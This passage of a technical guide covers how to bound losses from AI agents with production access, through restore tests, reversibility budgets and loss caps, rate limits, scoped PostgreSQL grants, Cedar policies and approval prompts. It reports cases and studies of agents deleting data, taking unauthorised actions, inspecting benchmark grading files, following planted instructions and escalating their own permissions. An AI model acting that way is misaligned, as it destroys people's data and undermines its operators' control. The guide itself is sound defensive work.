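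At GitLab's speed, a 2-terabyte database would take about 74 hours to copy. Copying it within the order company's four-hour RTO would require about 1,100 megabits per second and leave no time for anything else. A company can do this calculation before an outage, but it has to run a real restore to measure the speed.

The copy also lacked webhooks, which GitLab removes from its test environment so that tests don't trigger messages to customers' systems. Engineers had to load the original snapshot into a separate database and transfer the webhooks from there.

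GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately, but it was newer than the database, so some proposed changes appeared open even though their code was already part of the project. GitLab recreated missing projects from the surviving code, but without their issues and discussions.

A similar failure may have delayed a Swedish television series planned for release in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished season from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, instead blamed "the human factor". Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports that the premiere has moved to 2027.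 The backup had also failed, so the producers had to edit the whole series again from the raw footage.

### What a restore test should check

Grigorev's new routine would have caught GitLab's broken exports within a day. AWS makes its automated backup of his database at 02:00. At about 03:00, a program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then runs a query that counts the rows in one table. If the query works, the second program stops the new database, so Grigorev pays for its storage but not for a running server. The system then deletes the previous day's copy. As alexeyondata explains, the stopped database also gives him a recent copy he could start if the live one failed.

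A correct row count doesn't show that the contents are right. The order company's customer table would still have had the correct number of rows after the agent gave every customer the same address. Counting the rows in one table also doesn't check the other tables, or whether the website can use the restored database.

The order company could add these checks to its own nightly test:

| Check | A problem it could reveal |
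|---|---|
| Find the newest order | The backup is older than it should be |
| Count the different customer addresses | A mistake has overwritten many of them |
| Compare yesterday's order total with the payment company's | Orders are missing |
| Place a test order on a private copy of the website | A password, setting or table is missing |
| Record how long the restore took | The company can no longer meet its RTO |

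Under its current recovery policy, GitLab restores its main databases to a new server every day and runs queries on them. Every hour it also restores a randomly chosen disk of customers' code and checks for recent commits, which is a better test than a row count because an old backup would fail it. Four times a year, staff rehearse a disaster and measure how long recovery takes (RTO) and how much recent data is lost (RPO).

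GitLab doesn't require automated restore tests for files in object storage, reasoning that versioning and soft delete protect them. This is reasonable while both settings stay on. If an agent can change them, regularly deleting and restoring a test file would be worthwhile.

A restore test checks only the backup it restores. Grigorev's routine tests the automated backup, the kind that disappeared with his database in February. The separate backups he now keeps in S3 need their own test. The program that deletes yesterday's test copy needs permission to delete a database, so its credential should work only on test copies.

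Finally, the test should report its successes as well as its failures. GitLab assumed that no warning emails meant nothing was wrong. If the order company expects a success message by 04:00 every morning and alerts someone when none arrives, a broken email system will trigger the alert. The alert has to come from a separate system, or the same fault could block it.

### How many successful tests are enough

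A run of successful tests limits how unreliable a restore procedure is likely to be, but less tightly than people might expect. If each restore fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of restores fail, the chance of 30 successes in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A company that has had 30 straight successes can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 10%, but it can't rule out 5%, which would produce the same record about 21% of the time.

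Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For all but very small n, the answer is close to

p = 3 ÷ n

| Successes with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Reliability supported | Time with nightly tests | Time with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | About 90% | 1 month | 2.5 years |
| 300 | 1% | About 99% | 10 months | 25 years |

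A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so 299 successes and one failure would support a reliability of about 98.4%.

Some common formulas give misleading results when every test succeeds. To accept an undo procedure, Sah and colleagues required the lower limit on its success rate to be at least 85% in each of two sets of 20 trials. They calculated the limit as

s − 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

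where s is the share of trials that succeeded. If all 20 succeed, s is 1, the square root is zero, and the formula gives a lower limit of 100%. Twenty successes can't establish that a procedure never fails, and the 3 ÷ n rule gives a more sensible 85%. The researchers later checked their decisions with a better formula and none of them changed, but a company that used the first one could badly overestimate its backups.

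The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that conditions stay the same. Nightly restores of one database are not fully independent, because they share software, settings and credentials. If GitLab had successfully tested 300 exports before upgrading its database to version 9.6, those results would have been irrelevant afterwards. The order company should therefore restart its count of tests after any major change to its database or backup system.

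Conditions also differ between a test and an emergency. A scheduled test at 03:00 uses working credentials and a healthy network, while a real restore may begin with a revoked credential and an administrator who is asleep. The company should occasionally have someone other than the usual engineer restore the database from the written instructions, using only the accounts that would still work after an attack or a mistaken deletion. The company will never run this exercise 300 times, but even one attempt may reveal a missing password.

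## Setting and spending a reversibility budget

Even a well-tested restore sometimes fails, so an organisation has to decide how much loss it will accept from its agents. Site reliability engineers make a similar decision about downtime. If they aim to keep a service available 99.9% of the time, the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. In a 30-day month, which has 43,200 minutes, that allows 43.2 minutes of downtime.

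Google's *Embracing Risk* explains how teams there use such a budget. Product managers set a target for each quarter, and the monitoring system measures the result neutrally. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. If they use it up, they stop releasing while engineers make the service more reliable. Developers who want to launch something therefore have a reason to conserve the budget, and may themselves ask for more testing when little is left.

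### Two accounts instead of one

A downtime allowance renews each month, so a service that fails for 43 minutes in June gets another 43.2 minutes in July and works as well as before. But if an agent destroys June's orders, they are still missing in July, and any further loss adds to the first. Lost data is also harder to measure than downtime, because people may not notice it for weeks or months. An agent has no launch of its own to protect, so the harness and the provider's permissions have to enforce the limit.

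A reversibility budget therefore needs both a recovery allowance and a loss cap. The recovery allowance covers staff time, downtime and the cost of compensation, and it renews. The loss cap covers losses that nobody can recover, and it renews only if a person decides it should. The classes in *Revisable by Design* support keeping the two separate, since money can offset a compensable mistake but not an irreversible one.

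The order company's illustrative budget was one working day of repairs and one lost hour of orders per quarter. Divided into two accounts, it might look like this:

| | Recovery allowance | Loss cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Staff time spent on repairs, plus refunds and fees | Orders that nobody can recover |
| Limit | 8 hours and $500 in any 90 days | 10 orders, worth about $500 |
| Renewal | Automatic, as old incidents pass out of the 90 days | Only by the owner's decision, after a review |

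The budget needs a separate limit for disclosed data, because lost orders and published home addresses can't be measured in the same unit. The company could set that limit at zero.

Researchers have proposed similar limits called "irreversibility budgets", which are closer to this idea than the reversibility ratio is. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one for military agents. Each tool call has a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must pause for a person's authorisation when its running total reaches a limit set by the commander. In a hypothetical mission, each of eight drones has a limit of 5 and the group has a limit of 25, so the drones can't all use their full allowance. The weakness is that no call can score more than 1, so a drone that hasn't used any of its budget could take the worst possible action without having to pause, because that would use only a fifth of the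 budget.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids this by measuring losses in money. For each action, a trusted program outside the agent adds the loss likely to remain after recovery to a running total, and it refuses any action that would take the total over the limit.

### Estimating the expected loss

To set a budget, an organisation needs a rough idea of what its agents are likely to cost it. The following formula is an illustration, not an established standard:

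expected unrecovered loss = Σ N × e × (1 − r) × S

The sum runs over resource classes. For each class, N is the number of actions in the period, e is the share of those actions that are destructive errors, r is the probability of recovery, and S is the loss if recovery fails.

Suppose a company much larger than the order company has agents that make 4,000 database changes a month. One change in 2,000 is a destructive error, the company recovers from 99% of these errors, and a failed recovery costs $2 million. The expected loss is

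4,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $40,000 a month

Now suppose that 5% of the errors also destroy the backups. Recovery is possible only in the other 95% of cases, and succeeds in 99% of those, so r falls to 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%:

4,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.0595 × $2,000,000 = $238,000 a month

The agents make no more mistakes than before, but the expected loss is almost six times as high. The calculation also helps the company choose what to fix. Improving its restores from 99% to 99.9% while leaving the backups within the agents' reach would reduce the expected loss by only about $34,000, whereas moving the backups out of reach would reduce it by $198,000.

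Other classes add to the total. If agents also make 10,000 changes a month to product photographs, with the same error rate, a 90% recovery rate and a loss of $5,000 each time recovery fails, those changes add $2,500. The company should focus on the database.

### What the average hides

The $40,000 monthly cost is an average. In the first version of the example, about 98% of months cost nothing and the rest cost at least $2 million. With 24 errors a year, the chance of at least one failed recovery in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%. If errors sometimes destroy the backups, the chance is 77%. One failed recovery would ruin a company with $1.5 million in the bank, even though the monthly average looks like a routine expense.

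Finance has two common measures for rare, large losses. Value-at-risk is the loss that a company stays within in a chosen share of periods, such as 95% of months. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining 5%. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for pricing each of an agent's tool calls against a remaining reserve, uses both. Here, 98% of months have no loss, so the value-at-risk at 95% is zero, and a company that looked only at that measure would see no risk. The expected shortfall is $40,000 ÷ 0.05 = $800,000, because the entire expected loss falls in the worst 5% of months.

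The error rate is also hard to know. The expected loss is proportional to e, so if the true rate is one in 200, the expected loss is $400,000 instead of $40,000. By the 3 ÷ n rule for restore tests, a month of 4,000 changes without a destructive error is still consistent with a rate as high as one in 1,333. The company would need 6,000 such changes to support its assumption of one in 2,000, and would have to start counting again after changing the model or the harness.

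For these reasons, the expected loss should help set the budget, but a separate rule should decide which single risks are acceptable. Under that rule, an agent must not be able to take any single action that could cause an unrecoverable loss larger than the cap. With a cap of ten orders, the order company can't rely on its nightly backup and also let the agent delete the database, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. The larger company could divide its customers among ten databases with separate credentials and backups, so that one error would put about $200,000 at risk instead of $2 million.

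### Many agents and one account

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. A price alert made all of them more likely to buy at once. Every order was within its limit, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. It never exceeded its tolerance when the agents shared an account.

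With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, the factor was 48, an increase that would be expected with 20 times as many agents and no change to the limit. The researchers also chose the size of the burst, so neither figure predicts what a real company would lose. The simulation is more useful for comparing controls. For example, an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces got all of it past the individual limits, but only $459,000 past the shared account.

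Some evidence suggests that agents make the same mistake together. Mohammadi examined recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material that agents read. When several agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. An expected-loss formula that treats errors as independent will badly understate the chance of several errors in one afternoon.

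The shared account has to set money aside before an action, or two agents can spend the same allowance. Suppose the order company has already lost four orders out of its cap of ten, and two agents each propose a change that could lose five more. Checked separately, each would bring the total to nine, so both would pass, and together they could bring it to 14. If the first change reserves its five orders in advance, the account stands at nine and the second change has to wait. When the first finishes without harm, the harness releases the reservation. The rule is

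already lost + reserved + possible new loss ≤ cap

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that such reservations keep a task within its budget however many agents share it, provided that checking and reserving are a single step. They also point out that if every task gets a new budget, someone can get around the limit by dividing one job into 20 tasks and spending 20 budgets. With a cap of ten orders per task, the order company could lose 200 orders. The remedy is a rolling budget for the principal that covers all its tasks.

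The account also needs rules for its own failures. In Wei and Xiong's design, the system refuses an action if it can't reach the account, and it counts an action with an unknown result as spent budget until someone finds out what happened. They have not measured how well this works in practice. An account outage could stop routine work, which a company should consider before making every small change depend on the account.

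### Rate limits

An account can refuse only what it recognises as risky. A rate limit restricts the damage from deletions that everyone believed were harmless. The possible damage is

deletions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

Atlassian took 75 minutes from the first deletion to find the cause. Its script was deleting about 38 customer sites a minute and had finished long before then. At one site a minute, it would have deleted about 75 sites in that time, or perhaps somewhat more, because the first complaint could have come later with fewer customers affected.

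Turned around, the formula gives the fastest rate a company can allow:

deletions per minute = cap ÷ minutes until someone stops the agent

If the order company's staff can stop the agent within 30 minutes during the day, a cap of ten orders lets the agent delete one order record every three minutes. If nobody looks at alerts for ten hours overnight, the same cap allows one deletion an hour. The company may prefer to switch off deletions at night.

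A rate limit can fail to stop slow losses. Google contrasts a sudden loss, such as a million rows shrinking to ten within a minute, with a creeping one in which ten rows disappear every minute for weeks. A limit of ten rows a minute would permit the creeping loss, which would reach 302,400 rows after three weeks. Gmail runs automatic checks that find inconsistent data within 24 hours, and a check that caught this loss as quickly would limit it to 14,400 rows. A company can also cap the total number of deletions, so that after 100, say, the harness stops and waits for a person to review what the agent has removed. This works even when the company doesn't know how long detection would take.

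Both limits should apply to how much an agent deletes, not how many requests it makes. PocketOS lost its production database to a single request, which any limit on requests per minute would have allowed.

### Which error rate to use

Published studies offer several figures that look like error rates, but none measures how often an agent destroys something in ordinary use.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 combinations of agent and model on repairing or setting up test infrastructure. A language model checked the 16,511 commands kept from 515 attempts and flagged 27 (0.16%) as dangerous. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the benchmark's grading files, which would not delete a company's data, and two disabled a security feature. Only three, or about one command in 5,500, were destructive file operations.

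That rate could easily be too low. Gao and colleagues don't have a complete record of the commands that the review cleared, and they warn against reading the counts as a calibrated risk rate. The three destructive flags came from two of the 18 combinations, but the review evidently missed a common way of making a loss permanent. Thirteen of the 18 had at least one attempt in which the agent opened a damaged database before saving its log, which can discard the data needed for recovery.

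*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the production passwords, and several agents deleted both. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents took an unauthorised action in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness and the model. The harness had the larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and 27.7% in Claude Code. The agents ran with their permission checks disabled, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude Code behaves with approvals on.

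Wording also affected the results. In 76 paired scenarios, removing a paragraph that spelled out what the user had authorised raised one model's rate in Claude Code from zero to 17.1%. In the larger and more varied set, the same removal changed the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

The researchers kept only scenarios that could tempt a careless agent, so these are not the rates to expect in real deployments. "Unauthorised" also includes reading private files, which destroys nothing. *SNARE* (2026), which likewise searches for scenarios that provoke this behaviour, found it in 19.51% of 10,000 runs.

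These figures leave the formula's result largely uncertain. The table uses the larger company's 99% recovery and $2 million loss, so each destructive error adds $20,000 to the expected loss. For the two studies that count runs, the table assumes that the 4,000 monthly changes come from 200 runs and treats every unauthorised action as destructive, though some are not.

| Source of the rate | Errors a month | Expected monthly loss |
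|---|---|---|
| Assumption of one in 2,000 | 2 | $40,000 |
| Gao and colleagues, destructive flags only | 0.7 | $14,500 |
| Gao and colleagues, all 27 flags | 6.5 | $131,000 |
| Qu and colleagues, lowest rate | 0.4 | $8,000 |
| Qu and colleagues, highest rate | 55 | $1.1 million |
| *SNARE* | 39 | $780,000 |

The highest result is almost 140 times the lowest. A company should use its own logs as soon as it has enough of them.

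*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents of Anthropic's customers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure helps estimate N, the number of actions. It is not an error rate, since most of those emails were presumably intended. At 0.8%, 4,000 calls would include 32 irreversible ones.

Anthropic also estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard and that 73% had some human involvement. Claude made all these classifications, mostly from single calls, and could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated. The data ends in early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic warns that the averages can hide riskier uses. An agent that manages databases probably takes irreversible actions more often than one that edits code.

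Until a company has its own risk figures, it should guess high. In Mohammadi's simulation, charging actions at half their true risk led to a hidden overrun in 32% of runs. Charging them at four times their true risk blocked 95% of the proposed spending by value. That is a serious nuisance, but staff would notice and correct it the same day.

### When the budget runs out

Suppose the order company's agent makes these mistakes in one quarter:

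| Day | Mistake | Repair time | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Started the wrong kind of server | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 31 | Gave every customer the same address | 5 hours | 0 |
| 58 | Damaged part of the order table | 3 hours | 1 |

The repairs took 8.5 hours, so the company has exceeded its recovery allowance, although it has lost only one of the ten orders its loss cap permits. From day 58, the agent may read data and make changes that it can exactly undo, but a person has to approve anything else.

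*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model for the details. When a service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. The order company needs the same exceptions, with a person making or approving those changes. The policy also requires a review of any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. For an eight-hour allowance that is 96 minutes, so the second and third mistakes would each need a review.

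A freeze can last a long time. The order company's allowance has no room for nine weeks, until the address mistake passes out of the 90 days on day 121, and work will accumulate while the agent waits. Google Cloud (2018) warns that when developers keep building during a freeze, the held-back changes almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases. An agent's postponed changes carry a similar risk because the systems they were written for may have changed, so the agent should plan them again instead of running an old list.

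The company could shorten the freeze by approving exceptions, but it should record them separately. In Mohammadi's design, an approved exception has its own allocation and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged, so anyone can later see which risks a person chose to take. Allowing up to 50 exceptions per period in the simulation restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of approved exposure. Without a limit, tired approvers could grant so many exceptions that the budget would have little effect.

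Reaching the loss cap should have stricter consequences. An administrator should remove the agent's permission to change anything at the provider, since an agent with a shell may be able to get around the harness. Only someone who answers for the loss and did not assign the work should be able to restore that permission. At the order company, this is the owner. The agent's credentials must not allow it to edit the account or its limits. Wei and Xiong similarly require new human approval, involving more than one person, for each grant of authority over irreversible effects. Under Thurgood's policy, disagreements about how to count an incident go to the chief technology officer.

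The owner may decide that a limit was too strict. Google Cloud (2018) discusses a team that repeatedly exceeds a 43-minute budget by using 50 to 60 minutes, and suggests asking how much users mind. That question is sensible for repair time, but raising a loss cap just after an agent has exceeded it is riskier, because a cap that is raised whenever losses exceed it does not limit them.

### Counting small losses

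Small losses often escape attention because each seems too minor to investigate. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overspent and describes how retries costing a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan selected cases where this had happened, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

Calendar resets make the problem worse. If the recovery allowance reset each quarter, the agent could use eight hours of repairs on 31 March and another eight on 1 April. Google Cloud recommends a rolling period so that the response to an outage depends less on its date. In one of Mohammadi's tests, an attacker spread a series of actions over three periods, and resetting the budget each period let 72% of them through.

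The company should also add up losses by cause. Thurgood's policy does this for outages. If one type uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must plan a fix for the next quarter. With a cap of ten orders, the third order lost to the same fault would trigger this requirement. Without it, an agent that lost an order every week would have ten weeks before anyone had to act.

Losses should count from the day someone discovers them. Suppose the owner resets the loss cap in May, and staff discover in June that the agent destroyed four orders in March. Those four should count against the new cap, because the owner did not know about them when deciding to let the agent continue.

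## Conditions to meet before an agent is given access

A budget limits the damage from an agent that already has access. The organisation first has to decide what access to give it. The order company can base that decision on its register of resources and on the defaults that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for each class:

| Class | The agent may do alone | The agent may do after a confirmed snapshot | Needs a person's approval | Stays with people |
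|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Read the data its task needs | Nothing more | Reading anything outside the task | Deciding what the task needs |
| R1, restorable | Make changes whose undo has passed a test, then report them | Change data that it can put back itself from the saved copy | Any change whose snapshot failed | Testing the undo |
| R2, compensable | Spend from the recovery allowance | Nothing more | Anything above the allowance | Setting the allowance |
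| R3, hard to recover | Nothing | Nothing | Each action, with a snapshot first if it changes data | Changes to locks, backups and the agent's permissions |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing | Nothing | Each action, such as an email to a customer | Destroying the last copy of anything |

A snapshot often helps less than people expect. If only the database engineer can restore it, an agent that damages a table still needs the engineer to repair it. Any action that could damage the table is then R3, and the agent has to ask first.

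Reading data is R0, but it can make a later action riskier. Once an agent has read any, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats a call that could send data out as R4, unless the company has approved every destination in advance.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos scores its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

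Dayos classifies access requests as fully reversible, its first group, and a reviewer audits a sample of that group's actions biweekly. Waghmare and Sufi would classify them as R3, which seems safer. If the agent grants access to the wrong person, an administrator can withdraw it in a minute, but that person may already have read confidential files.

### One PostgreSQL database, from request to grant

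Suppose the order company's database runs PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, on Amazon's RDS service. An engineer wants an agent to correct the sales region on 3,000 completed orders so that the accountants can compare regions. The names and figures in this record are invented:

| Step | The company's record |
|---|---|
| Inventory | One production database. A trigger sends every changed order to an outside delivery company. |
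| Class at the time of the request | R4 |
| Missing safeguards | The trigger is too broad, and only the database engineer can recover old regions |
| Fix | Narrow the trigger, and save each old region in a history table |
| Class after the fix | R1 |
| Restore evidence | On a restored copy, the agent's account changed 500 regions and put back 490. It left ten that a colleague had edited in the meantime. |
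| Credential | One database role for this task, with a password that expires after two hours |
| Review date | In 30 days, or sooner if the model, harness, table or backup system changes |

A trigger is a command that the database runs automatically when data changes. Without the inventory, nobody would have expected a correction for the accountants to reach the delivery company. PostgreSQL can restrict a trigger to particular columns, so the engineer limits this one to the address and delivery status columns. That removes the outside effect and lowers the class to R3. The history table lowers it further to R1, because the agent can then restore the old regions without help.

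The database engineer creates the role and gives it three permissions:

```
GRANT SELECT (order_id, postcode, sales_region)
  ON orders TO region_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (sales_region) ON orders TO region_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON region_history TO region_agent;
```

The role can read three columns and change one, but it can't delete an order or drop the table. The worst it can do to the orders is put the wrong region on all of them, which can be reversed using the history table. A second trigger fills that table under another role's authority, so the agent can read the history but can't alter it. The agent's role must not own the orders table, because an owner can switch off its triggers. The role also needs no AWS permissions, since correcting a region doesn't involve changing the server.

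PostgreSQL's `VALID UNTIL` setting stops new password logins after a given time, but it does not close sessions that are already open. The harness therefore has to close the session after two hours. PostgreSQL can also limit how long a command may run, but a session can change its own limit, so the harness should enforce that too.

Before the agent gets access, someone logs in as `region_agent` and tries to delete an order, change a price and edit the history. Every attempt should fail. IMDA recommends trying forbidden actions like these before deployment. The company should do this on the restored copy, because an attempt that succeeded in production would cause the loss the test was meant to rule out.

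The company could go further and replace the `UPDATE` permission with a tool that accepts only an order number and one of its five regions. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from narrow tools in a different setting, configuring a computer network. Agents did the same task through either an ordinary shell or a tool that accepted structured requests, checked the result and rolled back failures. Over six matched runs, the agent using the shell failed every time, while the agent using the structured tool succeeded every time at about a tenth of the cost. If neither interface were better, the chance of all six differences favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%.

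The agents did not damage other customers' services with either interface. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network, which kept each customer's services separate, rather than to the agents' care. The pilot had at most 20 runs at each level. By the 3 ÷ n rule, even 20 runs without damage are consistent with a true damage rate of 15%.

### What this costs a small team

A small team may object that it can't afford all this. Suppose the work on the order database takes two days at $800 a day. The 210 orders lost in the 23:00 deletion were worth $10,500. If the only benefit were preventing such a loss, the work would have to reduce the chance of one by at least 15 percentage points ($1,600 ÷ $10,500) to pay for itself. It is doubtful that the work would reduce the chance that much for a single small correction.

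The team can also choose an option that takes less work. The agent can write the correction and the engineer can run it, so the agent needs no production access. Or the team can use a provider that includes some of the safeguards. Railway, for example, has a 48-hour undo window. It also gives short-lived tokens to agents that connect through its MCP server, as Abdelwahab explains, so no token has to be stored in a file on a developer's machine. Neither feature replaces an independent backup, but a small team doesn't have to build them itself. Much of the two days' work would also be useful for the next request.

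### Keeping the agent away from its own limits

The grant holds only if the agent can't change the conditions behind it. Someone other than the agent has to control each of these:

| Control | Who changes it at the order company | What the agent's role may do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion locks and retention windows | Security administrator | Read the settings |
| Backups and their schedule | Backup administrator | Read the result of the last restore test |
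| The agent's permissions and budget | Owner | Request a change |
| The log of the agent's actions | Security administrator | Nothing, because the harness writes it |

Withholding the obvious permissions isn't enough, because an agent may be able to get them indirectly. On AWS, it can do this if it can attach a policy to a role, create an access key for another user or assume a role with broader permissions. If permissions are managed in Terraform files, an agent that can approve its own changes to those files can also grant itself more permissions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises designing controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

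In a two-person company, one person will hold several of these duties. The owner can still use a separate account for backups and locks that no agent session ever uses. A waiting period can partly replace a second approver because it gives the owner time to notice a mistaken request.

People would soon stop checking all this by hand, so the company can automate the checks with policy as code. This means writing access rules in files that a program evaluates, so that the company can review and test them like other software. The program can check each proposed permission change and reject any that would let an agent's role alter a control in the table. It should also check the live account every night, because someone may have changed a permission directly in the console.

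Rules can also connect access to evidence. This illustration is in Cedar, a language for access rules:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"region_agent",
  action == Action::"UpdateSalesRegion",
  resource == Table::"orders"
)
when {
  context.hours_since_restore_test < 36 &&
  context.days_until_review > 0
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. If a rule permits access only within 36 hours of a successful restore test, and the test succeeds at 03:30 on Monday but fails on Tuesday, the agent loses access at 15:30 on Tuesday without anyone having to revoke it. The test system must supply the time since the last successful test, because an agent that could write that figure could extend its own access.

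Emergencies need a different rule. Suppose the database's disk fills at 03:00, and the on-call engineer wants the agent to enlarge it. The necessary permission, `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, also allows changes to deletion protection and automated backups. The company can give this permission to a small program that changes only the disk size, and let the agent call that program for one hour. A second person approves the exception. The agent's credential for calling the program contains an expiry time, which neither the agent nor the engineer can extend alone.

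The agent's changes remain in place after the exception expires, even though it can't make any more. A program should therefore compare the database's settings with the register afterwards and alert someone to any difference. If nobody is available to approve the exception, IMDA advises denying the action by default. The engineer can then enlarge the disk personally, which is slower but doesn't widen the agent's access.

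### Checking proposed changes against live dependencies

An agent with the correct permissions can still make a mistaken change. For example, it may be allowed to delete unused servers but be wrong about which ones are unused. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that checks for such mistakes. Instead of calling AWS directly, the agent submits a proposal, such as shutting down a named server. The system looks up what depends on that server and how much traffic it is handling, then applies written rules to approve the proposal, reject it or refer it to a person.

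Approval produces what He and Yu call an execution contract:

C = (a, r, t)

Here a is the permitted action, r is the resource and t is the time limit. OpenKedge then issues a temporary AWS credential that covers only that contract. If the agent tries to shut down a second server, AWS denies the request.

He and Yu tested OpenKedge on two infrastructure mistakes in simulation. In the first, an agent proposed shutting down a server it believed was unused, although other systems depended on it. In the second, an agent proposed shrinking a group of servers during peak traffic. OpenKedge blocked both. The rule check took 11 milliseconds on average, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to leave it out. Because the paper doesn't report how many trials it ran for these scenarios or how often the system blocked safe changes, the tests show that the method can work but not how reliably.

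The check finds only dependencies that someone has recorded. If the order company's accountant downloads figures from a server once a month, AWS's records may not show that anyone relies on it. The check might also approve deleting the company's log archive, because no running system depends on it, even though it is the only copy. The company therefore needs to check the action's class as well.

People also have to write the rules, which He and Yu acknowledge as a limitation. Their example rule stops an agent from overwriting a person's recent change only if the agent's trust score is below 0.8, so an agent with a score of 0.9 could overwrite the change a minute later. The paper's proof of correctness shows that the system carries out only approved changes, not that the approvals are right.

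He and Yu argue that better reasoning by the model is not enough, because the surrounding system must also check each change. Elaborate safeguards may remain necessary even if agents improve quickly, because companies will probably give better agents more work. If the error rate falls to a tenth and the number of changes rises twentyfold, the number of destructive errors doubles. Still, better models should make fewer mistakes, and a company with good records from its own agents could reasonably let them do more alone.

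Some losses are also unrelated to the model's ability. A perfect agent that received the wrong IDs might have deleted the same sites as Atlassian's script, and UniSuper lost its private cloud through its provider's mistake. Backups and locks would still be useful for the same reasons they were before agents.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every change can lead to approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop examining them. If one request in 2,000 is a destructive error, a reviewer who sees 50 requests a day will encounter an error about once every 40 working days. Approving without reading would be the right decision almost every other time, which makes it hard to stay careful.

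IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change a request and how long they take. A very low rejection rate may mean reviewers approve everything, or it may mean the agent rarely makes mistakes. To distinguish the two, the company could occasionally insert a request that a careful reviewer should refuse, with the harness set to discard it even if the reviewer approves it.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs to test whether classification reduces the number of prompts, comparing how often different policies would have triggered an approval prompt. The table covers 1,209 ordinary runs, none of which contained an attack. Its last column covers 29 other runs in which an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible.

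| Policy | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Harmful actions it would have stopped to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before actions judged high in severity | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask according to class, taking account of what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Classification therefore added nine requests instead of removing any. The user would have answered about 1.6 requests per run under either of the last two policies. The two gave the same count in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs, probably because nearly every write in these tasks belonged to a class that needs approval. A pre-approved budget for R2 actions could have reduced the number of requests, but the replay didn't give the agent one.

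The benefit came from which actions the policy covered. It covered 11 more harmful actions, all because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these visits as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody answered the requests, so the results can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

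A company can reduce approval prompts by remembering earlier answers, but this has its own risks. IMDA reports that in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for one session by default, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. Permanent permission may be fine for a command that lists files, but it is dangerous for `terraform apply`, which can do something completely different when the configuration or state file changes. An approval for such a command should cover only one saved plan.

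CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help reviewers. IMDA's example is a command that saves a compressed copy of a database in a file named after the day's date. The explanation describes this as read-only, which is true of the database. But the command will normally overwrite any backup already made that day, and if the new copy then fails partway through, the good backup is gone. A useful request would list everything the command writes or deletes and state how the company would recover it.

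Approval and recovery reduce losses in different ways, and a rough calculation shows why recovery usually deserves the money first. The larger company from the budget example makes 4,000 database changes a month, of which two are destructive errors that cost $2 million each if recovery fails. Suppose reviewers would catch 80% of those errors:

| Safeguards | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|
| Approval only, with no working recovery | $800,000 |
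| Recovery that works 99% of the time, with no approval | $40,000 |
| Both, if their failures are independent | $8,000 |

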